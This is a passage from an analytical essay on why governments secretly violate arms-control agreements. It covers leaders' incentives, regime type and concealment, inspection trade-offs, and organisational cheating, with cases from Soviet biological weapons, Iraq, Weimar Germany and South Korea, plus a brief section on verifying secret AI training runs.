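In the other four cases the leader was in office when the penalty came, but it mostly hurt other people. North Koreans lost fuel oil and Iranians lost income. American missiles hit Syrian bases, and Assad stayed in power for seven more years. Selectorate theory, which holds that some leaders need to protect only a few supporters, explains this better than time horizons do. An earlier penalty would not have changed much for such a leader unless it also reached the people who kept him in power.

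Putin also may not have regarded the end of the INF Treaty as a penalty. His government had talked about leaving for years. However, he offered a moratorium on deploying the missiles the treaty had banned and invited the United States to match it, which suggests that he wanted to avoid American missiles near Russia. The offer failed, partly because Western governments said that Russia had already deployed some 9M729s. Russia dropped the moratorium in August 2025 (Liang, 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*), after the United States had sent new ground-launched missiles to the Philippines for exercises.

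### Why five known violations can mislead

The two-to-six-year delays in the table may be too short, because the table includes only violations that were discovered, and those that stay hidden longer are more likely to be missing. If a secret programme had a 15 per cent chance of exposure each year, it would stay hidden for nearly seven years on average. But a researcher who looked six years after a group of such programmes began would know about only 62 per cent of them, and the average delay for those would be three years. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, stayed largely hidden for well over a decade.

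The table also leaves out leaders who were in similar positions and complied. Nursultan Nazarbayev ruled Kazakhstan for almost thirty years, and in the first years after independence he sent the country's Soviet nuclear warheads to Russia as he had promised. Four of the five violators had been in power for about five years or more. If four in five authoritarian leaders who kept their agreements had also been in power that long, tenure would not help predict who cheats. A proper test would compare leaders who cheated with leaders who did not, at the moment when each had an opportunity to cheat.

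Adversaries supplied most of the entries for the expected prize, and they can misjudge the motive for a violation even when they are right that it occurred. In the mid-1980s American officials disagreed about the purpose of the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. Richard Perle of the Defense Department linked such radars to a nationwide missile defence, while CIA officials thought that this one could provide early warning, according to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986). The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* described it as a possible "battle manager" that could direct interceptors over much of Soviet Asia.

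Perle believed Soviet leaders were preparing to escape the treaty altogether and would gain a large and lasting advantage, while the CIA believed they were saving money on a warning system. The physical evidence favoured the CIA's view from the start. The antennas tilted at 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet warning radars, while the radars that managed Moscow's missile defences tilted at 25. Soviet papers and Shevardnadze's explanation later supported the same view. If the archives had stayed closed, the table might list a nationwide missile defence as the expected gain, and Brezhnev would look like a patient leader planning for a decisive lead. No comparable archive is open for the 9M729. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* quotes an American compliance report that relies partly on Russia's earlier complaints about the INF Treaty as context for the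 violation. Those complaints are good evidence that Russia disliked the treaty but weaker evidence of what it wanted the missile for.

### Do authoritarian states typically break inconvenient limits?

All five violators in the table were authoritarian, and some analysts consider this typical. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge (2026) argues that democracies try to abide by arms treaties and autocracies often do not. Keith Payne goes further in the foreword, writing that "authoritarian states hostile to the West typically violate arms control restrictions that become inconvenient". Dodge lists German, Japanese and Soviet violations over a century and adds that Moscow rarely faced serious consequences for its violations.

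Part of this argument is persuasive, since authoritarian governments committed the gravest known secret violations of recent decades. Dodge also argues that elected leaders become invested in treaties and hesitate to admit that the other side is cheating. The slow American response to the 9M729 may be an example, although the difficulty of identifying the missile explains some of the delay. But violating an agreement did have consequences for the Soviet Union in the Krasnoyarsk case, where it had to give up the radar.

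"Typically" is much harder to defend, because it is a claim about a rate. Five violations would be typical if authoritarian states had belonged to eight inconvenient agreements, but not fifty. Nobody seems to have counted the inconvenient agreements that such states kept, and doing so would be difficult. If an analyst calls a limit inconvenient only when a government breaks it, the claim becomes true by definition. Authoritarian states have kept some inconvenient agreements. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States, and let American inspectors verify it. Dodge's oldest example also weakens the contrast between regimes, because Germany was a republic with an elected government when it began breaking the Versailles Treaty.

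Democracies have also breached arms agreements. South Korea disclosed in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000, when the country was already a democracy. The government said it had not known. The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2023, eleven years after the final deadline in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It reported the delay openly, and Russia missed the same deadline. Neither the South Korean nor the American breach gave the country a secret military advantage.

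Other accusations remain in dispute. The National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* records that Soviet officials defending the Krasnoyarsk radar pointed to a new American radar at Thule in Greenland. Shevardnadze later added one in England. The United States replied that the treaty allowed it to modernise radars at existing sites. Russia claimed that American target missiles, armed drones and the MK-41 launchers at a missile defence base in Romania violated the INF Treaty. The United States rejected all three charges. In August 2019, just over two weeks after the treaty ended, it fired a ground-launched cruise missile from an MK-41. The test showed that this type of launcher could fire such missiles, as Russia had said, but not that the launchers in Romania were set up to do so. North Korea also complained, correctly, that the reactors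 promised under the Agreed Framework were years behind schedule.

None of these disputes is clearly equivalent to hiding sarin or a weapons programme. But they make a simple count of violations unreliable, because each government tends to record its rival's doubtful conduct as a violation and its own as permitted by the treaty. Much of the public evidence also comes from American intelligence agencies, which watch Russia and North Korea more closely than they watch Britain.

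Dodge concludes that, given how Washington has practised arms control, the United States would probably be more secure without it. Even a high rate of cheating would not prove this, because arsenals might be larger without the agreements. For example, Russia had deployed several battalions of 9M729s in violation of the INF Treaty by late 2018, but the Soviet Union had destroyed all 654 of the SS-20s it had when it signed the treaty, each of which carried three warheads.

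## Regime type and the ability to hide a weapons programme

Other governments took about two to six years to discover the Soviet, North Korean, Russian, Iranian and Syrian violations. Many people would expect a democracy's secret to come out sooner, because more people could learn about it and disclose it publicly. If they are right, the political system affects both whether anyone catches a leader cheating and whether that leader is still in office when they do.

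### How a secret gets out

A weapons programme needs money, which in a democracy the legislature has to approve. Legislators who examine the accounts may ask about a large sum with no clear purpose. Opposition parties have a reason to pursue the answer, since a scandal could bring them to power, and newspapers have a reason to print it. Courts can force officials to hand over documents and can stop a minister from banning an article. Laws that protect people who report wrongdoing make it safer for an engineer to talk, and if he is free to emigrate, he can talk from a country where his government cannot easily arrest him.

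Democratic governments can close most of the channels through which a secret military programme might be exposed. They can hide the spending in another budget, swear a few senior legislators to secrecy and prosecute anyone who talks. Laws that protect whistleblowers often exclude people who give classified information to the press. In an autocracy, the only such channel may be emigration, usually by defection.

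Who discovers a violation also matters, because an arms agreement is at risk of collapse only when the other side learns of it. A legislature may keep quiet about a weapons programme it knows of, and a foreign spy may know about one that the legislature has never heard of.

### Why delay matters as well as detection

Secrecy makes a penalty less likely and also delays it. To isolate the delay, suppose that every secret programme is eventually discovered, and that the chance of discovery each year is an invented 40 per cent in an open society and 10 per cent in a closed one. Discovery then takes an average of two and a half years in the open society and ten in the closed one. The table shows how heavily the three leaders from the basic model weigh a penalty of 100 units that arrives on discovery.

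| Decision-maker | Open society | Closed society |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to stay | 93 | 76 |
| Survival rate 0.90 | 73 | 41 |
| Survival rate 0.75 | 52 | 21 |

In a closed society, the secure leader gives the penalty less than a fifth less weight than in an open one, while the least secure leader gives it less than half the weight. Secrecy therefore adds most to the temptation of a leader who expects to lose office soon. Openness can also make up for a short time in office. In the table, an elected leader with a survival rate of 0.90 in the open society gives the penalty almost the same weight as a secure autocrat in the closed one.

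If the programme takes six years and nobody can respond effectively once it is finished, the chance of discovery in time is 95 per cent in the open society and 47 per cent in the closed one.

### Germany in the 1920s

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. Germany had an elected parliament and a lively press, but its armed forces secretly broke several of these limits. Allied inspectors were working in Germany, so the army moved some of the forbidden work to Soviet Russia. The aircraft company Junkers agreed in 1922 to build planes near Moscow, and German pilots began training at Lipetsk in 1925.

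Junkers later quarrelled with the army over the company's losses and circulated a memorandum that reached members of parliament. On 3 December 1926 the Manchester Guardian reported on the army's cooperation with the Soviet Union. Philipp Scheidemann, a leading Social Democrat, described it to parliament on 16 December, and Wilhelm Marx's government lost a vote of confidence the next day. In 1927 a Berlin newspaper investigated a film company's finances and found that a naval captain, Walter Lohmann, had invested secret military funds in it. The defence minister resigned a few months later.

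The press, the opposition and suspicious accounts exposed the secret programme, as people expect in a democracy, but only about four years after the Junkers agreement. The consequences were small. Marx was chancellor again within six weeks. Between the newspaper report and Scheidemann's speech, the Allies had agreed to withdraw their inspectors from Germany, and they did so at the end of January. Pilots trained at Lipetsk until 1933. In 1928 a cabinet led by a Social Democrat approved its own secret rearmament programme.

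German courts mostly helped to keep the secret. In 1929 the magazine *Die Weltbühne* hinted that some German military aircraft were abroad. Two years later a court sentenced Walter Kreiser, who wrote the article, and the editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets.

### Vanunu, and secrets that democracies kept

Israel's nuclear programme shows how long a democracy can conceal weapons work, though it did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel never joined. Israel began building a reactor at Dimona in the late 1950s with French help, and its leaders raised part of the money from private donors abroad, outside the ordinary budget. American officials visited the site during the 1960s without finding the underground plant that separated plutonium. Israel probably had a usable weapon by 1967.

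Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Dimona until 1985, photographed the plant, left the country and gave his pictures to The Sunday Times in London. By the time the newspaper published them in October 1986, Israeli agents had lured him to Rome and abducted him. An Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

A leak to the press can come too late to be the first warning of a weapons programme. The public waited almost thirty years for Vanunu's evidence about Israel's arsenal. American intelligence had concluded long before he spoke that Israel had nuclear weapons, so he told foreign governments more about the size of the arsenal than about its existence.

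British newspapers, which Israel's military censor and Germany's courts could not control, published both Vanunu's photographs and the first detailed account of the German programme in Russia. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that foreign newspapers and the freedom to travel can do more to expose a secret programme than legal protection at home.

Other democracies have hidden large projects from their own legislatures. More than 100,000 people worked on the American atomic bomb during the Second World War. In 1943 a Senate committee led by Harry Truman asked about one of the factories, but dropped the matter at the secretary of war's request. Truman learned the details only after becoming president. Soviet spies had already told Moscow a great deal about the project, so the American government hid it better from Congress than from the Soviet Union. In peacetime, British governments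 of both main parties spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a project to upgrade the country's nuclear missiles, before Parliament heard about it in January 1980.

Neither project broke an arms treaty, and officials might have been more willing to reveal one they thought was illegal. Still, democracies can keep some secrets. Parts of a programme may become public while the rest continues, and by then the leader who approved it may have left office.

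### Iraq before 1991

Saddam Hussein had no free press or opposition party to fear in Iraq. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, he told his scientists to avoid sensitive foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies, according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter on Iraq. This instruction ruled out the plutonium route and large-scale enrichment with centrifuges, and the scientists made the most progress with electromagnetic separation instead.

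Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked its declared nuclear material. Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that the inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991. Israeli intelligence first heard about the secret enrichment work in 1989, seven years after Iraq reorganised its atomic energy commission to carry it out.

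Even regular inspections left gaps Iraq could use. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that Iraq later admitted planning to seize its highly enriched uranium just after the November 1990 inspection. It hoped to have the material ready for a weapon by April 1991. Defeat in the Gulf War stopped this plan and let inspectors find the wider programme, which no Iraqi newspaper, court or legislature had exposed.

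### The cheater's dilemma

The ceasefire resolution of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under inspection, and allowed the United Nations Security Council to lift sanctions once Iraq had complied. Braut-Hegghammer (2023) explained in a lecture based on Iraqi records and officials' papers that Iraq's weapons scientists wanted to declare everything. But Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's powerful son-in-law, decided to declare only what he thought other governments already knew.

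Inspectors soon photographed a convoy of trucks carrying undeclared nuclear equipment. Iraq then secretly destroyed many of the weapons it had not declared, and admitted this only in March 1992. The inspectors were trying to account for every warhead, but they could no longer establish how many there had been because nobody had supervised the destruction.

Braut-Hegghammer (2020) calls the resulting problem the "cheater's dilemma". Each new disclosure proved that Iraq had lied before, and both disclosure and further denial made the Security Council less likely to lift sanctions. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but claimed that it had never put them into weapons. Kamil defected to Jordan the next month. Fearing what he would reveal, Iraq handed over boxes of documents that it said he had hidden on his chicken farm. The CIA concluded in 2004 that this had been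 a genuine attempt to tell the truth, but at the time it strengthened Iraq's reputation for deceit.

Saddam also had trouble getting his own officials to disclose information. Braut-Hegghammer found that ministers spent hours pleading with staff to believe that an order to cooperate was real. Some staff still refused, and others hid documents in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the regime to fall. Senior officials doubted Saddam when he told them Iraq had no such weapons, and he kept asking them to confirm that no programme was active. This suggests that the weak oversight common under personalist rulers made disarmament hard to verify even from inside the regime.

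*Sanctions with Inspectors* objects that this account blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. Iraq also had good reason to think that compliance would bring it nothing. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, rejected the idea that the Security Council should lift sanctions if Iraq met its disarmament obligations, and in 1998 Congress made it American policy to overthrow Saddam. Recordings of his meetings show that he and his advisers discussed this problem in private, where they had little reason to pretend for Washington's benefit. The objection is persuasive for the later 1990s but explains less about the spring of 1991, when Kamil began hiding programmes before Iraq had tested whether honesty would bring relief.

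A leader who gives up a forbidden weapons programme may still be punished for it, and if he expects this, he has less reason to stop. The problem is not inevitable, though. South Africa destroyed many of the records of its nuclear weapons before revealing in 1993 that it had built six, yet it satisfied inspectors by giving them very wide access.

### When inspections reveal too much

Iraq had another reason to resist inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections thorough enough to reassure a rival may also give the rival information it could use to defeat the inspected country. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

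In their model, one government can arm in secret and another monitors it. The first can admit inspectors or rely on its rival's spies and satellites to confirm that it is complying. An agreement without inspectors can deter cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

Here δ is the discount factor, λ is the chance that a year of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two governments save by avoiding conflict, and k is the yearly cost of the work. W is the value of conflict to the arming government once it has the weapon, and V is what it gets if the agreement collapses. "Conflict" can mean war, sanctions or an arms race.

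Suppose that the disputed issues are worth 1 unit a year and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so they are worth 10 in total. In a conflict now, the monitoring government would get 5, the arming government would get 4, and 1 would be lost. With the new weapon, the arming government would get 8. Each year of secret work lowers its payoff by 0.1 and has a one-in-five chance of success. For an agreement to hold, the monitoring government must have at least a 61 per cent chance of detecting the work each year. If spies and satellites give it only a 30 per cent chance, the agreement needs inspectors.

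Inspectors can raise the detection rate, but what they learn may make an attack more tempting. In this example, if inspections raise the value of a conflict to the monitoring government from 5 to more than about 5.3, no agreement works, however well inspectors detect cheating. The monitoring government could use what it has learned to attack, and the other government could expel the inspectors and race to arm. Together, these alternatives are worth more to the two governments than the agreement.

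Without this trade-off, an agreement is always possible in the model, however tempting the weapon. The arming government could accept inspections strict enough to expose cheating at once, and both sides would avoid the losses from conflict.

Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in different settings. Between the world wars, governments limited large warships because spies could count them in the shipyards. Britain opposed inspections of other forces partly because its own stocks of war material were dangerously low. In the 1980s the United States first demanded the right to inspect Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept the same inspections itself. The two sides agreed to the INF Treaty after American officials devised narrower inspections, including a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted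 ones.

Iraq is the clearest example of the trade-off. The office that hid its weapons programmes also protected Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to hide forbidden work. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that, if inspections had not endangered Saddam, Iraq would have accepted them in full and the two countries would have avoided war in 2003. Their conclusion is too strong, given Albright's statement. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds evidence that fear of inspections drove Iraqi behaviour mainly in the later 1990s, especially after 1998.

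According to the theory, inspections carry less risk for a country with a free press and civilian-owned facilities, because inspectors learn little that outsiders could not already find out. A closed government has more to hide besides weapons, such as corruption or dissent in the army, so it can hide a violation more easily but also has more reasons other than cheating to refuse inspection. A rival that treats every refusal as proof of cheating will sometimes be wrong, as the United States was about Iraq.

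Geography also limits inspections. Coe and Vaynman cite British and French officials who believed Allied supervision of German disarmament had worked. But the supervision covered only Germany, and the German pilots were in Russia.

### When the other side's leadership is changing

A change of leader makes it harder to judge whether a rival intends to comply. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that this uncertainty can make an arms agreement more likely. A government that was sure its rival would cheat may now think an agreement is worth the risk, but only with intrusive inspections. Governments that trusted each other may replace an informal understanding with a written agreement and light monitoring.

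Suppose an agreement is worth 3 units to a state if its rival complies and minus 4 if the rival cheats. Intrusive inspections reduce the loss from cheating to 1 unit but lower the agreement's value by half a unit in either case. If the rival is 90 per cent likely to cheat, the agreement loses value on average with or without inspections. If a new leader reduces that chance to 50 per cent, the agreement is worth half a unit on average with inspections but still loses half a unit without them. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the agreement is worth more on average without inspections.

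When Ronald Reagan and his advisers met in September 1987 to settle the remaining issues in the INF Treaty, they disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Vaynman thinks such doubts probably helped the two sides reach agreement.

Her argument is about when governments sign agreements and what monitoring they demand, not whether the new leader later cheats. It may also apply less well to an autocrat who has just taken power. Other governments will want intrusive inspections because they know little about him, but he may fear that inspectors will help his domestic rivals before he has secured his position.

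### Finding a hidden data centre

A secret AI training run would leave different evidence from a bomb programme. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that a large cluster of AI chips uses a lot of power, needs cooling and networking, and depends on a concentrated supply chain. Satellites and customs records could reveal some of this under any political system. In a democracy, there would usually also be planning applications, company accounts and complaints from people living nearby.

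Parliamentary control of spending might matter less than it did for earlier weapons, because private companies build many data centres with their own money. Investors would ask questions, but a government could give the company a classified contract and forbid it to answer. If the government used an existing data centre, there might be no new building to see and no unusual demand for power. Exposure would then depend on records of how the chips were used, or on staff who understood the work and were willing to talk.

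Inspectors could examine those records, but the trade-off between verification and secrecy would be severe. Daley points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, so its records could also reveal military work or a company's training methods. He proposes monitoring that would report only whether a run complied with the agreement, but says it "remains conjecture" whether this can work against a determined state.

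Daley gives no detection rates, and there seems to be no public test of how often outsiders would find a data centre that a government was trying to hide. Allison and Herzog's work on nuclear programmes gives some reason for caution, because they expect AI to improve concealment steadily, while detection improves in jumps, often after a crisis has exposed a failure. Their model gives detection a starting score of 50 and concealment 20, but they chose these numbers to represent detection's current advantage and did not measure them.

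The greater difficulty is that discovery may come too late. Daley warns that discovering a forbidden training run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Finke estimates that a large data centre takes twelve months to build. At the invented exposure rates used earlier, an open society would have only a 40 per cent chance of discovering the project before the building was finished, and a closed society would have a 10 per cent chance. The German press and parliament took about four years to uncover their country's secret weapons programme.

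A secret is also more likely to leak when more people know it. Junkers managers, Vanunu and Kamil all had inside knowledge and a reason to share it. A secret AI training run would probably need far fewer people than a nuclear programme, and fewer still if AI systems did much of the technical work.

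## Violations kept going by military and scientific organisations

Some violations began before a leader took power and continued after he left. Officials who hide a weapons programme from foreign governments can also hide it from their own leader, and in a few cases the people responsible may never have asked for his approval. In the models discussed so far, by contrast, one leader decides whether to cheat and weighs the consequences over his own time in office.

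### How an organisation keeps a violation going

A secret programme provides budget and jobs to the institute running it long before it produces a weapon. Suppose these benefits are worth 1 unit a year, and each year there is a 15 per cent chance of an exposure that would end the work. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, the institute gains by continuing unless exposure would also cost it more than about seven years of these benefits. Sanctions might cost the country far more than that, but the institute would bear only a small part of the cost.

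Secrecy lets the officials who run a programme control what their leader learns about it. The few people allowed to know about the programme are usually those officials, and the auditors and rival ministries who might contradict them have no access.

A new leader who does learn of a violation has to decide whether to admit it. Suppose an admission would immediately do him 10 units of harm by angering generals and losing trust abroad, while exposure by someone else would do him 30. If the yearly chance of exposure is again 15 per cent, a leader with a survival rate of 0.90 in the earlier model puts the expected harm from staying silent at about 15 units, so he admits the violation. A leader with a survival rate of 0.75 puts it at less than 9, so he says nothing. Repeating the old denial, as Gorbachev's government did over the Krasnoyarsk radar, makes a later admission more damaging.

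### The Soviet decision to expand germ warfare

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. According to a scientist cited in Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016), the programme was so unproductive by the late 1960s that the military command considered closing it. Zilinskas credits two men with its revival. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo (the Communist Party's ruling committee), wanted money for genetic engineering and argued that the country needed it for weapons. Several former colleagues said he had little interest in weapons. He supposedly remarked that nobody would fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who had directed the army's biological weapons work since 1954, wanted to save his programme from colleagues who thought nuclear weapons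 had made it unnecessary.

Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that Leonid Brezhnev's government approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971. The following April, it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The programme violated the convention from March 1975, when the convention took effect. Brezhnev did approve this violation, but it is unclear how much he decided himself. Zilinskas thinks that Brezhnev backed the new biology in general and left its military uses to the General Staff, as he did with most military questions. This account is a reconstruction, because the Soviet documents on the decision are still secret.

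The programme grew to between 40 and 50 sites. Many belonged to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organisation. At its virus institute, only 30 of 4,200 employees had clearance to know that the work was offensive, according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013). The others were told that it was civilian or defensive, although one senior scientist thought only a child could have believed this. The KGB told scientists that the United States was doing the same but never showed them evidence. Smirnov served under Khrushchev, Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko, and stayed in charge until he retired in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev took power.

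### What Gorbachev knew

By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing the programme under the name "Special Problems". Negotiators were working on a ban on chemical weapons, which would bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. The Politburo planned to destroy the stockpiles and the equipment for filling weapons within 18 months and to keep the rest. According to the slides, the Defence Ministry and Biopreparat obtained one extension after another, into 1990. Leitenberg writes that destruction apparently began only in late 1989. These delays are good evidence that the organisations resisted their leaders. But the Politburo itself chose to keep the research, which was also illegal if its purpose was to develop weapons.

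In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, uses internal documents to show how officials reacted. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed sharing some information with the United States, including about a 1979 anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said, and the Foreign Ministry withdrew the wording the next day.

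The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990 (Leitenberg dates it to March). Their governments wanted the Soviet Union to end the programme and offered to settle the matter without publicity. At Gorbachev's request, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent him a letter about the programme on 15 May. Hoffman calls the letter very selective. The University of Maryland slides list Gorbachev, Zaikov, Yazov and the head of the KGB as the only four people who "know everything", but Gorbachev relied on the other three for much of what he knew.

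Officials in the Foreign Ministry knew that the government was lying. When Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, brought a draft reply to the protest, a deputy foreign minister told him that he knew "none of what is written here is true". Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, nevertheless told his American counterpart in August that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when American and British leaders or officials pressed the Soviet government to close the programme. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed.

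The main dispute is about the years before the protest. Leitenberg is certain, based on Politburo papers, that Gorbachev knew the Soviet Union had an illegal offensive programme. Hoffman finds Gorbachev's role unclear until Zaikov's letter. Nobody disputes that Gorbachev knew something by May 1990 and continued to deny the programme.

Leitenberg attributes Gorbachev's failure to his weakness. Soviet republics were demanding independence, food was short, and he had turned for support to the KGB and the military, whom he would have had to confront. He was in the position of the insecure leader in the example, who loses less by staying silent than by admitting the violation. Weakness explains his failure in 1990 and 1991 much better than in 1987, when he was strong enough to sign away missiles that the army probably valued more than anthrax.

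### What Yeltsin ordered

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of Russia, could blame the violation on a state that no longer existed, so admitting it was less damaging to him. He told the American and British governments privately that the Soviets had lied, publicly acknowledged the programme under American pressure, and ordered its end in April 1992. The officials who had run it advised him to continue. He promised to dismiss them but never did. One of them, Anatoly Kuntsevich, headed the commission Yeltsin had set up to deal with the programme.

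After another defector reported that the work was continuing, the United States and Britain obtained a joint statement with Russia in September 1992 that provided for visits to suspect sites. Kelly (2002), in *Verification Yearbook 2002*, describes what followed. Yeltsin ordered an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute, but the American and British observers had to ask the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The inquiry found nothing wrong with the institute's current work. Visitors to four civilian sites in 1993 and 1994 faced strict limits on where they could go, yet at three of the sites they saw signs of apparently military activity since 1975, such as large-scale production in hardened buildings and space for weapons-filling lines.

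Russia never let Britain and the United States into its military laboratories. In an earlier round of talks, the two governments had agreed that Russians could visit Western sites in return. Davis (2014), a British analyst who had helped to question Pasechnik, writes in *The Elephant in the Room* that Russia used this agreement to demand access it knew they would refuse. The talks ended in 1996.

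Yeltsin complained that his deputies were obstructing him and that he could not find out what was happening. Zilinskas accepts that the Defence Ministry undermined Yeltsin. The slides summarising the history that Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote together are harsher, describing him as either never serious or completely incompetent. Leitenberg writes that nobody outside knows whether the programme ever fully closed. Davis lists what Russia has not accounted for, including the strains developed for weapons and the stocks for growing more. Since Vladimir Putin took over, Russia has officially maintained that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. The documents and the defectors' accounts make that very hard to believe, but they do not show what the closed laboratories do now.

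### The CIA's toxins

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and toxins the following February, and ordered American stocks destroyed. In May 1975 a search of a CIA storeroom in Washington found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom. Frank Church's Senate committee held public hearings that September and published them as a volume of *Intelligence Activities* (1976).

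Nathan Gordon, the CIA chemist responsible for the toxins in 1970, told the Church Committee that nobody had ordered him to find and destroy them. Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons* reports that the order should have come from Richard Helms, the director, through the head of technical services. Gordon had the toxins moved to the storeroom from Fort Detrick, an army laboratory that kept them for the CIA. One explanation in the article is that people could not bear to see the toxin destroyed because it takes so much shellfish to make a gram. A CIA account says that other staff who knew the project had the impression that the toxins had already been destroyed, although they could find no record of it.

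Time describes evidence that mid-level officials deliberately ignored the president. Helms called the episode an aberration. The toxins would have stayed in the storeroom whether officials deliberately disobeyed the order or nobody passed it on, and the testimony fits both explanations.

For most of those five years the CIA was disobeying a president rather than breaking a treaty, because the Biological Weapons Convention took effect only in March 1975. The convention covers toxins held without a peaceful purpose, but it gave members nine months to destroy what they had. The toxins were discovered in May, within that period, so they probably did not yet put the United States in breach. If nobody had searched the storeroom, the United States could have been in breach by the end of December. Gerald Ford would then have been responsible for a violation that no president had chosen and that he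 knew nothing about.

The FBI and the army also worked against Nixon's decision. They had been feeding the Soviet Union false information through a double agent, and after November 1969 they used him to claim that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg writes that the National Security Council, which advises the president, learned of this only in early 1971. The deception could have encouraged the Soviet expansion, but Leitenberg found no mention of it in the Soviet papers he obtained and concludes from interviews that it made no difference.

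### South Korea's enriched uranium

In August 2004 South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that scientists at a state institute had enriched uranium four years earlier. They had vaporised the metal and used lasers to separate uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) reports that the scientists started with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium and produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. The enrichment averaged about 10 per cent and peaked at 77 per cent. A bomb would need tens of thousands of times as much enriched uranium, usually at a higher enrichment.

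The enrichment could have been lawful under inspection, so South Korea's breach was its failure to report the material, the experiments and the facilities. The inspectors also found earlier unreported work. Scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982, and in the 1980s they had made about 154 kilograms of uranium metal, some of which was used in the laser experiments. The failures to report ran from 1982 to 2000 and continued after the change to democracy, under four presidents, the first a military ruler and the last a former dissident.

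The South Korean government said it had known nothing about the laser experiments until June 2004. It said only the research institute's president had authorised the experiments, which involved about 14 scientists and were part of a larger project on other metals. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* supports this account, reporting that the research institute did not tell its ministry until late June and seems to have thought it could conceal such a small amount of nuclear material.

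Other findings make it harder to believe that the government did not know. South Korea refused the inspectors' requests to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. It let them visit in March 2004 but did not allow them to take samples, and it kept insisting that the laser research used no nuclear material. Inspectors had found traces of the plutonium in 1997 and asked about them in 1999, but South Korea acknowledged the experiment only in 2004. The Independent quotes diplomats at the agency who pointed out that the scientists were government employees at a government site.

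The inspectors called the failures a matter of serious concern, but judged the quantities insignificant and saw no sign that the work had continued. The agency's board closed its discussion in November 2004.

### Whose time horizon counts

Smirnov ran the Soviet programme for 31 years, longer than any Soviet leader held power, and an organisation can last even longer. If it has a 2 per cent chance of being closed each year, its effective discount factor in the earlier model is about 0.95. It would take on the programme with the late prize if that prize were worth 5.7 units, which is less than either of the insecure leaders would need. If the organisation bore only a tenth of the penalties, a prize of less than 0.6 units would be enough.

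A director near retirement may care little about year 8, but his successor usually comes from the same organisation and has the same budget to defend. A change of national leader may therefore neither start nor stop a violation. The German army's secret rearmament in the 1920s, for example, continued through many changes of government. Other states that judge a country's intentions by its new president could easily overestimate or underestimate the risk of a violation.

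Penalties can fail to reach these organisations for the same reason. Leader-specific punishment would have given Yeltsin a fresh start in 1992 while the officials who ran the programme kept their jobs. Sanctions on Russia would have hurt millions of people before they affected a military laboratory. Measures aimed at the organisations may have worked better. American and European programmes paid to convert Biopreparat's institutes and the Agriculture Ministry's sites to civilian work, and Leitenberg writes that this gave outsiders access and assurance that the work there was legitimate. Selection may explain part of this success, since these sites were easier to open than the military laboratories, which stayed closed. Still, funding for civilian projects gives scientists less to lose when secret work ends.

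### Rogue officials as an excuse

A leader caught cheating has reason to blame his subordinates, and foreign governments may find it convenient to believe him. Until 1995, American reports on Russian compliance said that Yeltsin wanted to end the biological weapons programme, which allowed Washington to complain about it without breaking with him.

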